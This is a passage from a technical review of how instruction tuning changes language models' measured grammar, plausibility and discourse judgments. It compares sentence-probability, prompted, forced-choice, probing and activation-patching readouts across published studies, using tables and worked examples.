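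### How far prompts depart from probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares direct probabilities with metalinguistic prompts on four tasks.

| Task | Direct readout | Prompted readout | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a sentence's last word | Probability of the true word | Probability of that word after a question | 606 |
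| Choose the more plausible last word | "The archer released the arrow" against "interview" | The same two words after a question | 395 |
| Judge one sentence | Probabilities of the two sentences in a pair | Yes against No for each sentence | 735 pairs |
| Choose the better sentence | The same probabilities | 1 against 2 | The same pairs |

Each task had three prompts. In the word tasks, one prompt put the question first and ended with the unfinished sentence, so that the model could answer by continuing it. Another started with the sentence and ended with a question and the word "Answer:". The third used an instruction and fell somewhere between these two formats.

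The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. Direct probabilities gave the best results in nearly every case. Hu and Levy also measured how well the size of a model's preference under each prompt correlated with the preference in its direct probabilities for the same item. The correlation generally weakened down the table, and it was weaker for prompts ending in a separate question than for prompts the model could answer by continuing a sentence. Their conclusion that failure on a prompt doesn't show that a model lacks a rule of grammar seems right.

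The comparison is less fair to prompting in the third task. The direct method only had to rank two sentences, while the prompted method had to give "Yes" more probability than "No" for one sentence and less for the other. A bias towards "Yes" would lower only the prompted score. All the models that did better than chance improved when the prompt included both sentences.

The study also can't show how tuning affects the gap between direct probability and prompting, because five of the six models were instruction-tuned and none was tested alongside its own base model. In a small test in Chinese, prompting did better than direct probability. One tuned OpenAI model chose the better sentence in about 60% of pairs by direct probability and 80% by prompting. Hu and Levy suggest that the prompts gave the model Chinese context that a sentence alone didn't.

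Later studies found that the advantage of direct probabilities depends on model size. Across 21 open models, Song and colleagues found direct probabilities more accurate below 70 billion parameters and prompts more accurate from 70 billion up. But the two readouts often failed on different pairs. Their agreement was about 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each readout were right on 90% of pairs, only about a third of each readout's errors would also be errors under the other.

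Researchers disagree about which readout comes closest to competence. Hu and Levy suggest that sentence probability reflects competence, while answers to prompts reflect performance. He et al. class both as performance and treat the probe as the measure of competence. Pasternak compares sentence probability to producing language and prompting to understanding it, and so treats neither as the true measure. A claim that tuning "left competence unchanged" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which readout the study used.

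### How a readout can favour one model

Post-training trains a model on text in a chat template, which a bare sentence lacks. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, suggest that a tuned model's probability for a bare sentence may partly reflect a preference for dialogue. This could explain why the tuned Gemma 4 31B scored 58.9% when judged by sentence probability and 88.3% when judged by the probability of Yes against No. Only the difference between the two sentences' probabilities counts, so the missing template matters only if it affects one sentence more than the other, for example by changing the odds of "is" against "are" or of the words that follow.

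Pasternak handled this by scoring each sentence as an assistant's reply inside the template. A base model has no equivalent format, so it's best to score the tuned model with and without the template and report both results.

The template doesn't remove stylistic preferences, however. Pasternak tested 17 tuned models on 282 pairs in which emphasis decides the better sentence. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Sentence probability beat chance in every model, but forced choice did much better in the larger Gemma 4 models, reaching 95.3% in the largest. Pasternak attributes the difference to tuned models rarely using capitals or bold type unasked, which distorts the probabilities of sentences containing them. Forced choice avoids the problem because the model only has to read the sentences.

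To test this, Pasternak marked emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Forced choice lost less accuracy than sentence probability, and the number of cases where it was significantly better rose from five to twelve. This supports the explanation, but the test included no base models, so it can't show that tuning causes the problem.

Questions put base models at a disadvantage because these models may continue a question instead of answering it. Ide and colleagues therefore ended the base models' prompts with "Answer:" and gave the tuned models their chat templates. White and Arase also put the request for Yes or No after the sentence for base models and before it for tuned ones. Such changes are sensible if the aim is to get the best from each model, but part of the measured effect of tuning may then come from the different prompts.

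A few solved examples can show a base model what to do. They should use constructions other than the one being tested, so that they don't teach the rule, and should include each answer equally often, in mixed order. The tuned model should get the same examples. Neither Hu and Levy nor Ide and colleagues tried this, so we can't tell from their results how much a few examples would reduce the base models' difficulty.

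### When the model would write something else

Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers always produces a score, even when the model is not about to write any of them. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asks how many of 100 readers would answer correctly. The permitted replies are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave almost all its probability to the letter A, because it was answering the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together received about five trillionths of the probability, but rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 still produces an ordinary-looking forecast.

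Guo and colleagues propose checking the option mass, which is the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens:

$$\mu(c) = \sum_{t \in F} p(t \mid c).$$

Here $c$ is the full prompt and $F$ is the set of different first tokens. The median option mass was below one half in all nine tuned models tested. Starting the model's reply for it with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median above one half in all nine. In three Qwen3 models, the chance that the forecast ranked a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one rose from 49% to 62%.

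Formatting can cause the same problem. Two models' templates left out a final space, so the most likely next token was often a space. In another model, all five numbers began with the same token, so it was impossible to tell them apart by their first token.

Low option mass is a warning sign, but it doesn't determine whether a score is useful. Even after the fix, the Qwen3 forecasts had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%. In a separate test on trivia questions, comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" ranked the models' correct answers above their wrong ones 86% of the time, even though the two words together had a median probability below one ten-millionth.

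This problem can arise when a linguistic test asks a model to judge a sentence that is a question, because the model may answer the question instead of judging it. Researchers comparing a base and a tuned model should report the option mass for both and read some of each model's unconstrained output.

### One sentence pair, three readouts

The following figures are invented. They show how a single sentence pair can support opposite conclusions about tuning.

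The base model gives "The key to the cabinets is on the table" a log-probability of −30.1 and the version with "are" −31.3, so the grammatical sentence scores higher by 1.2 when measured by sentence probability. The tuned model, tested without its template, gives the same two sentences −36.8 and −36.4, so the ungrammatical one scores higher by 0.4.

Under Yes against No, the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.020 and "No" 0.010 for the right sentence, and 0.020 and 0.008 for the wrong one. It gets the pair wrong because the odds of "Yes" are higher for the wrong sentence (2.5) than for the right one (2). Its option mass, the total probability of "Yes" and "No", is only about 3%, which suggests that it would have written something else. The tuned model gives 0.90 and 0.10 for the right sentence, and 0.60 and 0.40 for the wrong one. It gets the pair right, with odds of 9 for the right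 sentence and 1.5 for the wrong one.

In forced choice, the base model gives the right sentence a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The tuned model gives it 0.90 and 0.70. Averaged over the two orders, both models give the right sentence the higher probability.

| Readout | Base | Tuned | Apparent effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | +1.2 (right) | −0.4 (wrong) | Harm |
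| Yes against No | −0.2 (wrong) | +1.8 (right) | Improvement |
| Forced choice, both orders | +0.5 (right) | +1.5 (right) | None in accuracy |

The numbers are differences in log-probability or log-odds, so they are comparable only within a row.

### Reporting a grid

A study should report every model under every readout, instead of choosing one readout and attributing the result to tuning. The results of Ide and colleagues already cover every combination. The table shows the change in BLiMP accuracy, in percentage points, from each base model to its tuned version.

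| Readout | Llama-3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2 57B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | −2.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Sentence in a frame | −0.9 | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Yes against No | +15.3 | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| Forced choice | +4.5 | +4.0 | +1.7 |

Tuning lowered the scores from both kinds of sentence probability in all three model pairs and raised the forced-choice scores in all three. A researcher who used only one of these readouts would have reached a consistent but one-sided conclusion. The Yes-against-No readout showed a large gain for Llama-3 and none for the others. Results are also mixed when each model is scored on the best of its four readouts. Tuning then adds 4.5 points for Llama-3, changes almost nothing for Mixtral and lowers Qwen2's score by 2.2 points. Three pairs are too few to establish any of these patterns as general.

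A fuller grid would add the tuned model's sentence probabilities inside its template, free generation, probes and the option mass. Some patterns to look for:

| Pattern in the grid | Most likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability gets worse, answers to questions get better | Tuning improved the model's handling of questions, and its grammar may be unchanged | Compare probes |
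| The tuned model fails on bare sentences but succeeds inside its template | The bare format misrepresents the tuned model | Report both scores |
| The base model fails on questions and has a low option mass | The base model isn't answering the question | Add examples or begin the answer for it |
| Yes/No accuracy changes with a fixed cut-off but not when comparing sentences | Tuning changed how readily the model answers "Yes" | Report the share of "Yes" answers |
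| Output scores fall but probes stay level | The information is still present, but the model uses it less | Try other prompts and examples |
| All readouts change in the same direction, including probes | Tuning probably changed what the model represents | Repeat with other model pairs |

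## Testing grammar and plausibility

Researchers can test grammar by running every readout on a ready-made collection of sentences. *BLiMP*, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, with one construction per set. Linguists wrote the templates and a program filled in the words. People's combined judgments of the pairs matched the intended answers 96.4% of the time.

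One pair of this kind is "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". Suppose a model gives "this" a probability of 2% after "Victoria finds" and "these" 1%, and then gives "book" 1% after "this" and 0.01% after "these". (These numbers are invented.) The acceptable sentence leads by

$$\log\frac{0.02}{0.01} + \log\frac{0.01}{0.0001} \approx 0.7 + 4.6 = 5.3.$$

Only the second term reflects agreement, because the first compares the probabilities of the two words before the noun appears, when both are still grammatical. A model that has learned the agreement rule would still get the pair wrong if it made "these" more than a hundred times as likely as "this" at that point. That would be odd in a base model, but a tuned model given text unlike its training data may strongly favour one word for reasons unrelated to grammar.

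An overall score also hides large differences between constructions. In tests with common words, White and Arase found that seven base models averaged over 96% on pairs like the one about Victoria's book. The same models averaged 13.5% on one type of long sentence, where an embedded clause needs a word like "who" instead of "that". Guessing would give 50%, so the models systematically preferred the wrong sentence.

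### FreqBLiMP before and after tuning

White and Arase's benchmark, FreqBLiMP, rebuilds all 67 sets three times, once each with common, rare and very rare words. They tested the base and tuned versions of three large models. The table gives the percentage of pairs the models got right, averaged over the three word lists.

| Model | Sentence probability: base | Tuned | Change | Yes against No: base | Tuned | Change |
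|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4 | 58.9 | −18.5 | 81.1 | 88.3 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3 | 76.4 | +1.1 | 82.7 | 85.1 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 75.2 | −1.4 | 85.9 | 87.2 | +1.3 |

Tuning lowered the three models' average score from 76.4% to 70.2% under sentence probability and raised it from 83.2% to 86.9% under Yes against No. Nearly all of the fall comes from Gemma, which dropped 18.5 points, while the other two models changed by an average of −0.15 points. Gemma also accounts for two-thirds of the total gain under Yes against No, though the other two models improved there as well.

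In White and Arase's tests, tuning lowered Llama's accuracy under sentence probability by 0.6 points with common words, but raised it by 1.4 with rare words and 2.6 with very rare ones. This contradicts their statement that tuning "consistently reduces" accuracy under this measure. Testing only common words would have shown a loss in all three models.

Gemma's fall is probably not a loss of grammar. With very rare words, the acceptable sentence's average lead in log-probability barely changed, from 2.62 in the base model to 2.58 in the tuned one, yet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 58.3%. This can happen only if the differences for individual pairs became much more spread out. If they followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would have risen from about 4 to about 12. So the tuned model still favours grammatical sentences on average, but much larger swings in probability reverse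 the preference in many pairs. The same model also had the best Yes-against-No score in the study.

The cause of the swings is unclear. Putting each sentence in a frame that describes it as grammatically acceptable raised tuned Gemma's score to 66.2%, still 13.8 points below the base model's score with the same frame. White and Arase suggest that a preference for dialogue is the cause, and scoring the sentences inside the chat template would test this more directly. A breakdown by construction would also help, but the paper gives one only for base models.

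Tuning looks less favourable in a fourth pair, Qwen2.5 7B. White and Arase report that the tuned version "improves only modestly", from 73.9% under sentence probability to 78.7% under Yes against No, but this compares two readouts of the same model. The base version scored 77.9% and 81.7%, so tuning lowered the scores by 4.0 and 3.0 points respectively. The paper doesn't break the tuned model's scores down by word list, but both overall scores are below the base model's score on every list.

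Ide and colleagues tested three more pairs on the original BLiMP, bringing the total to seven. Under sentence probability, tuning lowered the score in six of the seven, with a median change of −1.4 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least six of seven would go the same way about 12% of the time. Under Yes against No, four scores rose and three fell, with a median change of +1.3 points. The best estimates are therefore a small loss under sentence probability and a small gain under Yes against No, but both are uncertain. The seven pairs also include closely related models, such as Llama-3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, and both studies used different prompts for base and tuned models in the Yes-against-No test.

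### Rare words

The word lists offer another way to check what tuning changes. Words on the common list occur about 3 to 300 times per million words of English, while words on the very rare list occur at most about once in six million. A model that has learned a general rule should apply it to "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" as easily as to a sentence with common words, such as one about a book.

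The base models mostly did this. Switching from common to very rare words made the acceptable sentences much less probable, but lowered average accuracy under sentence probability by only 1.5 points. The losses were largest where the answer depends on a particular word. For example, a verb can form a passive only if it takes an object, so "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" is acceptable and "Andrea isn't responded by Irene" is not. On pairs like this, the average score of six base models under Yes against No fell from 91.4% to 76.2%. It also fell from 90.5% to 72.6% on a set of pairs about "himself" and "herself", where the right answer depends on the gender of nouns such as "bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun.

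Rare words improved accuracy on some agreement tests. One set has a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers". The wrong verb, "have", looks plausible because "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence. With very rare words such as "gamine" and "zombis", there is no familiar sequence to mislead the model, and accuracy on this set rose from 82.3% to 87.3%.

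Some of the losses come from the test sentences. White and Arase asked three native speakers to judge 720 pairs. In the constructions where models did worse with rarer words, the speakers' correct choices also fell with rarer words, from 97.7% to 87.7%, not counting pairs they couldn't decide. The share they couldn't decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, often because they didn't know the words. Counting only the pairs where at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence reduced the models' loss on these constructions from 6.7 points to 4.2.

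Tuning hardly changed the effect of rare words on Yes-against-No judgments. Llama scored 4.5 points lower on very rare words than on common ones, both before and after tuning. The gap was 1.6 points before tuning and 1.4 after for Gemma, and 1.6 and 1.2 for Qwen2.5 72B. If tuning had taught the models which rare verbs take objects, these gaps should have shrunk more. The higher scores after tuning therefore more likely come from better handling of the question than from new knowledge about words. This evidence is indirect, though, because the averages cover all 67 constructions, most of which don't depend on such knowledge.

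### Do probes show unchanged competence?

He et al. compared base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. They tested grammar with pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and meaning with pairs about everyday concepts, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". They used probes, sentence probabilities and prompts on both sets of pairs.

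The probes' scores didn't differ significantly between base and chat models, and the difference was close to zero in every layer. After tuning, the prompted scores rose significantly on grammar but stayed about the same on meaning. He et al. conclude that instruction tuning improves performance without changing competence much.

The evidence that tuning leaves competence unchanged is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The study compares only three pairs of models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a non-significant difference can't rule out a moderate one. The probes also averaged 97% on syntax, which leaves almost no room for tuning to improve the score. The conclusion about tuning is also based only on English. The study includes Chinese and German test sets, but its analysis of those languages uses only base models because tuning had made so little difference in the earlier results.

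The method could also miss changes caused by tuning, because the researchers trained a new classifier for each model. If tuning rearranged how a model represents grammaticality, the new classifier would learn the new arrangement and score as well as before. A stricter test would train the classifier on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned one. If it still worked well, that would mean the representation had stayed much the same, although failure could have several causes.

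The contrast between grammar and meaning is also doubtful because the two were tested with different prompts. The grammar prompt showed two numbered sentences and asked for "1" or "2". The meaning prompt asked a question such as "What can absorb shocks?", and the study compared the probabilities of "helmet" and "cap". A base model can answer the meaning question by continuing the text, but to answer the grammar prompt it has to connect a number with a sentence. Tuning gives a model a lot of practice with numbered options, so it may have raised the grammar scores because of the prompt format. To separate this effect from a real difference between grammar and meaning, a study would have to test both in both formats.

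*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), a much larger probing study, reached a different conclusion about tuning. Across 59 models, instruction tuning improved results on word structure (morphology) and sentence structure (syntax), and had mixed effects on word meaning, reasoning and discourse. The benchmark contains 208 datasets covering these five areas. It uses probes to test linguistic competence separately from the ability to follow instructions. One task, for example, is to identify a word's part of speech from the model's internal state.

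The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues' probes classify whole sentences as acceptable or not, and their syntax scores were already near the maximum. *Holmes* covers many more tasks, including ones about single words, so it has more room to detect an improvement. It also probes only the last layer. He and colleagues found that sentences grouped clearly by type of grammatical contrast in Llama-2's middle layers, but the groups broke up in the last one. If tuning preserved more of this information up to the last layer, scores on *Holmes* would rise even though the model had learned no new grammar. But He and colleagues saw no such rise in the last layer on their own tasks, so this explanation would have to apply mainly to other kinds of linguistic information.

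Waldis and colleagues read the mixed results as a hint that tuning is superficial. The gains in morphology and syntax could just as reasonably be read as evidence against that view, since the superficial alignment hypothesis gives no reason to expect changes in how well a network represents parts of speech. Evidence from before *Holmes* doesn't help much here, because almost none of the 274 earlier probing studies that Waldis and colleagues reviewed had included instruction-tuned models.

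### Agreement inside the network

Probes can't show which information a model uses, but interventions on the network can. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* looks for the attention heads that matter for subject-verb agreement. An attention head is a small component that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a model has hundreds of them. The method, activation patching, works like this for English:

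1. Give the model "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" and record the output of every head. The right continuation is "speaks".
2. Give it the same prompt with "I", where the right continuation is "speak".
3. Run the "I" prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its output from the "he" prompt.
4. Measure how far this restores the preference for "speaks".

Let $\Delta$ be the log of the probability of "speaks" divided by that of "speak". The importance of a head is

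$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{I}}}{\Delta_{\text{he}} - \Delta_{\text{I}}}.$$

A head with $M = 0$ has no effect, and one with $M = 1$ would restore the whole preference by itself. The study computes $M$ for every head to map the heads involved in agreement, then correlates the maps of different languages. In the main experiments, the average correlation between languages whose verbs change in this way was 0.59.

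Tuning had only small and inconsistent effects on this similarity in five matched pairs of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. But the similarity tended to rise during the pretraining of BLOOM, a multilingual model with public checkpoints. This shows that the measure can detect changes from training, so the small effect of tuning is less likely to be the result of an insensitive measure.

But the study kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, because it was looking for the heads behind successful agreement. This limits what the study can show about tuning, since any verbs that tuning had made a model fail on would have dropped out of the analysis. Correlating the base and tuned maps for a single language would show more directly whether tuning changes which heads the model uses for agreement.

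### Choosing "a" or "an", "is" or "are"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether models choose a word that agrees with one they haven't written yet. They used base and tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the first test, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". In the second, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should lead to "is", because one dog remains.

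Tuning had opposite effects on the two tests. From 1.7 billion parameters up, the base models chose "an" slightly more often than the tuned models when it was right. The tuned models did much better at choosing "is", and only they eventually became reliable at it. Both base and tuned models did well when the right answer was the more common word, "a" or "are". The gain on "is" therefore can't come just from writing "is" more often everywhere, since that would have produced errors on "are".

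When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the base models still gave the right number. They could work out that one dog was left, but the result didn't affect their choice of verb, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain their failures on "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the first test resembles pretraining text, while the second involves mathematics, which developers emphasise in tuning. This is plausible but incomplete, because the base models could already do the sum. Perhaps tuned models have had more practice at writing correct sentences about small quantities, or training may have made them better at using a result before stating it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

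Neither test measures only knowledge of an agreement rule. A model that writes "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is" may be about to write "bookkeeper", which would be grammatical. The slightly lower "an" scores after tuning could mean that tuned models favour other nouns. "There are 1 dog" is a clearer error, and smaller models did produce sentences like it. Researchers using such tests should let the model finish the sentence and then check whether the words agree. Agreement that depends on what a conversation is about needs different tests, because all of these prompts stand alone.

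### Plausible and implausible events

A sentence can be grammatical and still describe something unlikely. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested whether models can tell the difference, using base and tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters. They had three sets of sentence pairs:

- Two people swap roles: "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".
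- A person and a thing swap roles: "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".
- The object changes: "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle".

The table shows how often the plausible sentence had the higher probability, in per cent, before and after tuning.

| Pairs | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 82 → 73 | 79 → 74 | 71 → 71 |
| Person and thing | 95 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 93 → 93 |
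| Changed object | 91 → 93 | 92 → 91 | 93 → 93 |

Kauf and colleagues conclude that tuning generally doesn't change this readout's sensitivity to plausibility, although it sometimes lowers it. This fits the two easier sets, where no score changed by more than three points. On the pairs with two people, however, the average fell by 4.7 points, and Mistral's nine-point loss was statistically significant. Those significance tests compare sentences within one model. Across the three models, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about −16 to +7 points, so the data are consistent with either a large loss or none.

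A drop in score on this set would matter more than a drop on the others, because these pairs are the hardest to solve by shortcuts. Both sentences contain the same words, and both a nanny and a boy can teach. To prefer the right sentence, the model has to work out the subject and object from the grammar and combine that with knowledge of who usually tutors whom. In a short version of the study, *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues trace the tuned models' slightly lower scores mainly to active sentences. This is surprising because the passive versions, such as "The boy was tutored by the nanny", are more complex.

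In a second experiment, the full study put sentences in context. "She had a little beak" is odd after "The girl was cute" but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary". Context mostly changed sentence probabilities in the expected way in both base and tuned models.

The effect of tuning looked very different when Mistral was tested with prompts. On the sentence pairs with two people, the base model scored 63% and the tuned model 84% when they had to choose the more plausible sentence. When they had to rate each sentence from 1 to 7, the score rose from 46% to 61% with tuning. When they had to answer Yes or No for each sentence, and a pair counted only if both answers were right, it rose from 14% to 46%. Guessing would give 25% on this last test.

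For one model and one set of sentences, tuning lowered the score by 9 points under sentence probability and raised it by 21 under forced choice. The model's best score under any method barely changed, from 82% before tuning to 84% after. Ide and colleagues found the same pattern for grammar in Llama-3 70B, but the other models here didn't show it. Falcon and MPT stayed at chance on every prompt, before and after tuning, and only their sentence probabilities showed that they could tell plausible events from implausible ones.

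## Testing coreference and discourse

Most grammar tests cover only single sentences. To follow a text, a reader also has to work out what each pronoun refers to and how each clause relates to the one before. Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person or thing, as "Anna" and "she" do in "Anna looked out the window. She saw that the rain had stopped." Coherence relations are the links between clauses. A clause may explain the one before it, give its result, contrast with it or describe what happened next.

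Verbs influence both coreference and discourse. People usually continue "John scared Mary because" by writing about John, and "John feared Mary because" by writing about Mary. Psycholinguists call this bias implicit causality, because the verb implies who caused the feeling. The two sentences have the same structure, so a habit of choosing the subject can't explain the difference. The preference reverses after "and so", as in "John scared Mary, and so she ran away" and "John feared Mary, and so he ran away."

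Researchers measure these biases with a continuation task. They give people or a model an opening such as "John feared Mary because" and record who the continuation is about. "She had a terrible temper" counts as a reference to the object and "he was a nervous man" as a reference to the subject. Both continuations are acceptable English, so the task has no correct answer and measures only how closely a model's choices match people's.

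Implicit causality verbs also create a coherence bias. When people continue "Mary fascinated Peter" after a full stop, about 60% of what they write explains the event. The two biases together determine who comes up next. If $r$ is the person mentioned and $c$ the coherence relation, then

$$P(r) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(r \mid c).$$

In German data that Torgrim Solstad and Oliver Bott published in 2022, people completing sentences with verbs like "admire" wrote about the object 94.2% of the time after "because". After "and so" they wrote about the subject 77.7% of the time, leaving 22.3% for the object. If a writer produces only explanations and results, and 80% are explanations, the object comes up in 0.8 × 94.2 + 0.2 × 22.3 ≈ 80% of continuations. With 20% explanations, it comes up in about 37%. A model could therefore match people exactly after each connective and still favour the opposite person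 when the prompt contains no connective, because it writes a different proportion of explanations.

### Implicit causality before and after tuning

Small language models from before 2023 showed weak or no implicit causality, whereas chatbots showed a strong effect. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, openings such as "Gary scared Anna because". ChatGPT wrote about the object in 95% of completions after verbs like "fear" and almost never after verbs like "scare". Vicuna's figures were 89% and 1%. But the chatbots were larger than the earlier models and had also been tuned. Cai and colleagues tested no base models, so either difference could explain the stronger effect.

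*Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in German, each with and without instruction tuning, to separate the effects of size and tuning. The models were Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Mistral NeMo with 12 billion. Each wrote whole continuations, since the first word after "because" doesn't always show who the clause is about.

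The first experiment used 19 verbs like "fascinate", where the subject causes the feeling, and 19 like "admire", where the object does. With two connectives and 40 pairs of names in both orders, that made 6,080 continuations per model. For each verb, the researchers computed how often the continuation was about the subject after "because" and after "and so". In people, these two rates are strongly negatively correlated, because verbs that lead them to write about the subject after one connective lead them to write about the object after the other. The table shows the correlation between the two rates.

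| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3B | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Llama 8B | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| Mistral 12B | −0.73 | −0.92 |
| People | −0.94 | |

Every model moved towards the human value, but most of the change came in the two middle-sized models, which an average over all four would hide. The base Llama models failed mainly on "because". The 3B and 8B base models already distinguished the two kinds of verb after "and so", but only their tuned versions did after "because". Kankowski and colleagues suggest that "and so" is easier because a result usually concerns the person affected, whatever the verb, while an explanation depends on the verb's meaning. Size may not be the reason Mistral did best, since its maker and training data also differ.

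The second experiment tested the coherence bias. The prompts ended in a comma instead of a connective, so the model had to choose the relation. People wrote explanations 81% of the time, while all four base models did so only 15–17% of the time. The base models mostly wrote clauses with "when", "while", "but" or "and". Tuning raised the share of explanations to between 41% and 93% in the three larger models, but the tuned Llama 1B wrote them only 12% of the time. In the two larger Llamas, the increase was limited to verbs like "admire". Only the tuned Mistral, at 93%, wrote mostly explanations for both kinds of verb. None of the models wrote clauses describing a result.

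This is the clearest evidence so far that tuning changes how models connect clauses, but some of the change may come from how the models were tested. Only the tuned models got a system prompt, which told them to continue the sentence and write nothing else. The base models saw only the opening of the sentence, which could also have been the start of a story. In the second experiment, the researchers also dropped 8% to 51% of the continuations, depending on the model. Most of these were main clauses and relative clauses, which had no connective to show the relation. If tuning changed how often a model wrote such clauses, the percentages before and after tuning cover different parts of its output.

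Kankowski and colleagues conclude that tuning brings out biases a model has already learned in pretraining but can't create them, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. They rely on Llama 1B, which they say acquired no bias from tuning because it had none before. Their own statistics don't quite support this, because the tuned Llama 1B distinguished the two kinds of verb after "and so" and its base version did not. Perhaps the base version had the knowledge but didn't show it in this test. Giving the base models a few completed sentences with other kinds of verbs as examples would help to settle this. If the bias then appeared, the models had already learned it in pretraining.

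### Is a stronger bias than people's more human-like?

When continuing sentences with verbs like "admire" after "and so", the tuned Mistral wrote about the subject 96.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people. Kankowski and colleagues describe this as outperforming humans, which makes sense only if a stronger bias is better. If the test measures human-likeness, the model is off by 18.5 points, slightly more than a model that chose the subject 60% of the time would be.

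One way to score such errors is to ask how well the model's percentages would predict people's answers. If people choose the subject with probability $p$ and the model with probability $q$, the model's extra loss, compared with a perfect prediction, is

$$D = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With $p = 0.777$ and $q = 0.962$, $D$ is 0.23, compared with only 0.16 for a coin flip ($q = 0.5$). By this measure, the tuned Mistral predicts people worse than chance here, because it assigns so little probability to an answer that people give more than a fifth of the time. For explanations, $D$ is 0.08 for the tuned model, which explains 93% of the time against 81% for humans, and 1.03 for a base model, which explains 16% of the time. Tuning made Mistral far more human-like in how often it explains, although the tuned model exceeded the human figure in both cases.

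The overshoot is consistent with sharpening, a shift of probability towards the options that were already most probable. But the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random. With this method, a model that gave the subject exactly 77.7% of its probability for every verb might produce it nearly every time. The researchers also used beam search for the base models, and at least one base Llama had already passed the human level on these sentences, at 88.6%. Testing whether tuning sharpened the distribution would require sampling many continuations at random from each model or comparing the probabilities directly.

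### Side remarks and verb agreement

Discourse also affects how people process grammar. Readers of "The waitress who sat near the girls were unhappy" are less disturbed by "were" than they would be if the sentence had "girl", because the plural noun near the verb interferes. Psycholinguists call this agreement attraction. In reading experiments published in 2024, Sanghee Kim and Ming Xiang found that the effect disappears when commas turn the clause into a side remark, as in "The waitress, who sat near the girls, were unhappy". It remains in "The musicians, who the reviewer praise highly, will win a Grammy", where the wrong verb is inside the side remark and the interfering noun, "musicians", is what the whole sentence is about.

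Kim and Davis, in *Discourse Sensitivity in Attraction Effects* (2025), tested 25 models on the same materials. They used surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word given the words before it, in place of reading time. The effect is

$$\Delta = S(\text{verb} \mid \text{plural noun}) - S(\text{verb} \mid \text{singular noun}),$$

where $S$ is surprisal. If "were" has a probability of 2% after "girls" and 1% after "girl", then $\Delta = -\log 2 \approx -0.7$, and the negative value indicates attraction. A model had to pass three tests to match people:

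- **Discourse Attraction.** In sentences like the one about the waitress, attraction is stronger without commas than with them.
- **Standard Attraction.** In sentences like the one about the musicians, attraction occurs with and without commas. A strong version also requires the two effects to be about the same size.
- **Grammatical Asymmetry.** When the verb is correct, the interfering noun has no effect.

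No model passed Grammatical Asymmetry. The table counts how many passed the other two.

| Models | Number | Discourse Attraction | Standard Attraction (strong) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on dialogue, under 1B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Plain, up to 6B | 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Plain, 7B to 13B | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Instruction-tuned, 7B to 13B | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Kim and Davis conclude that small models trained on dialogue did best and that instruction tuning did not help. But the dialogue models had an advantage only on the first test. Three of the five showed no attraction in the side remark about the musicians, so they failed even the weak version of the second test. These three may have treated commas as a barrier regardless of what the sentence was about. One of the five dialogue models passed both tests, compared with three of the eight small plain models.

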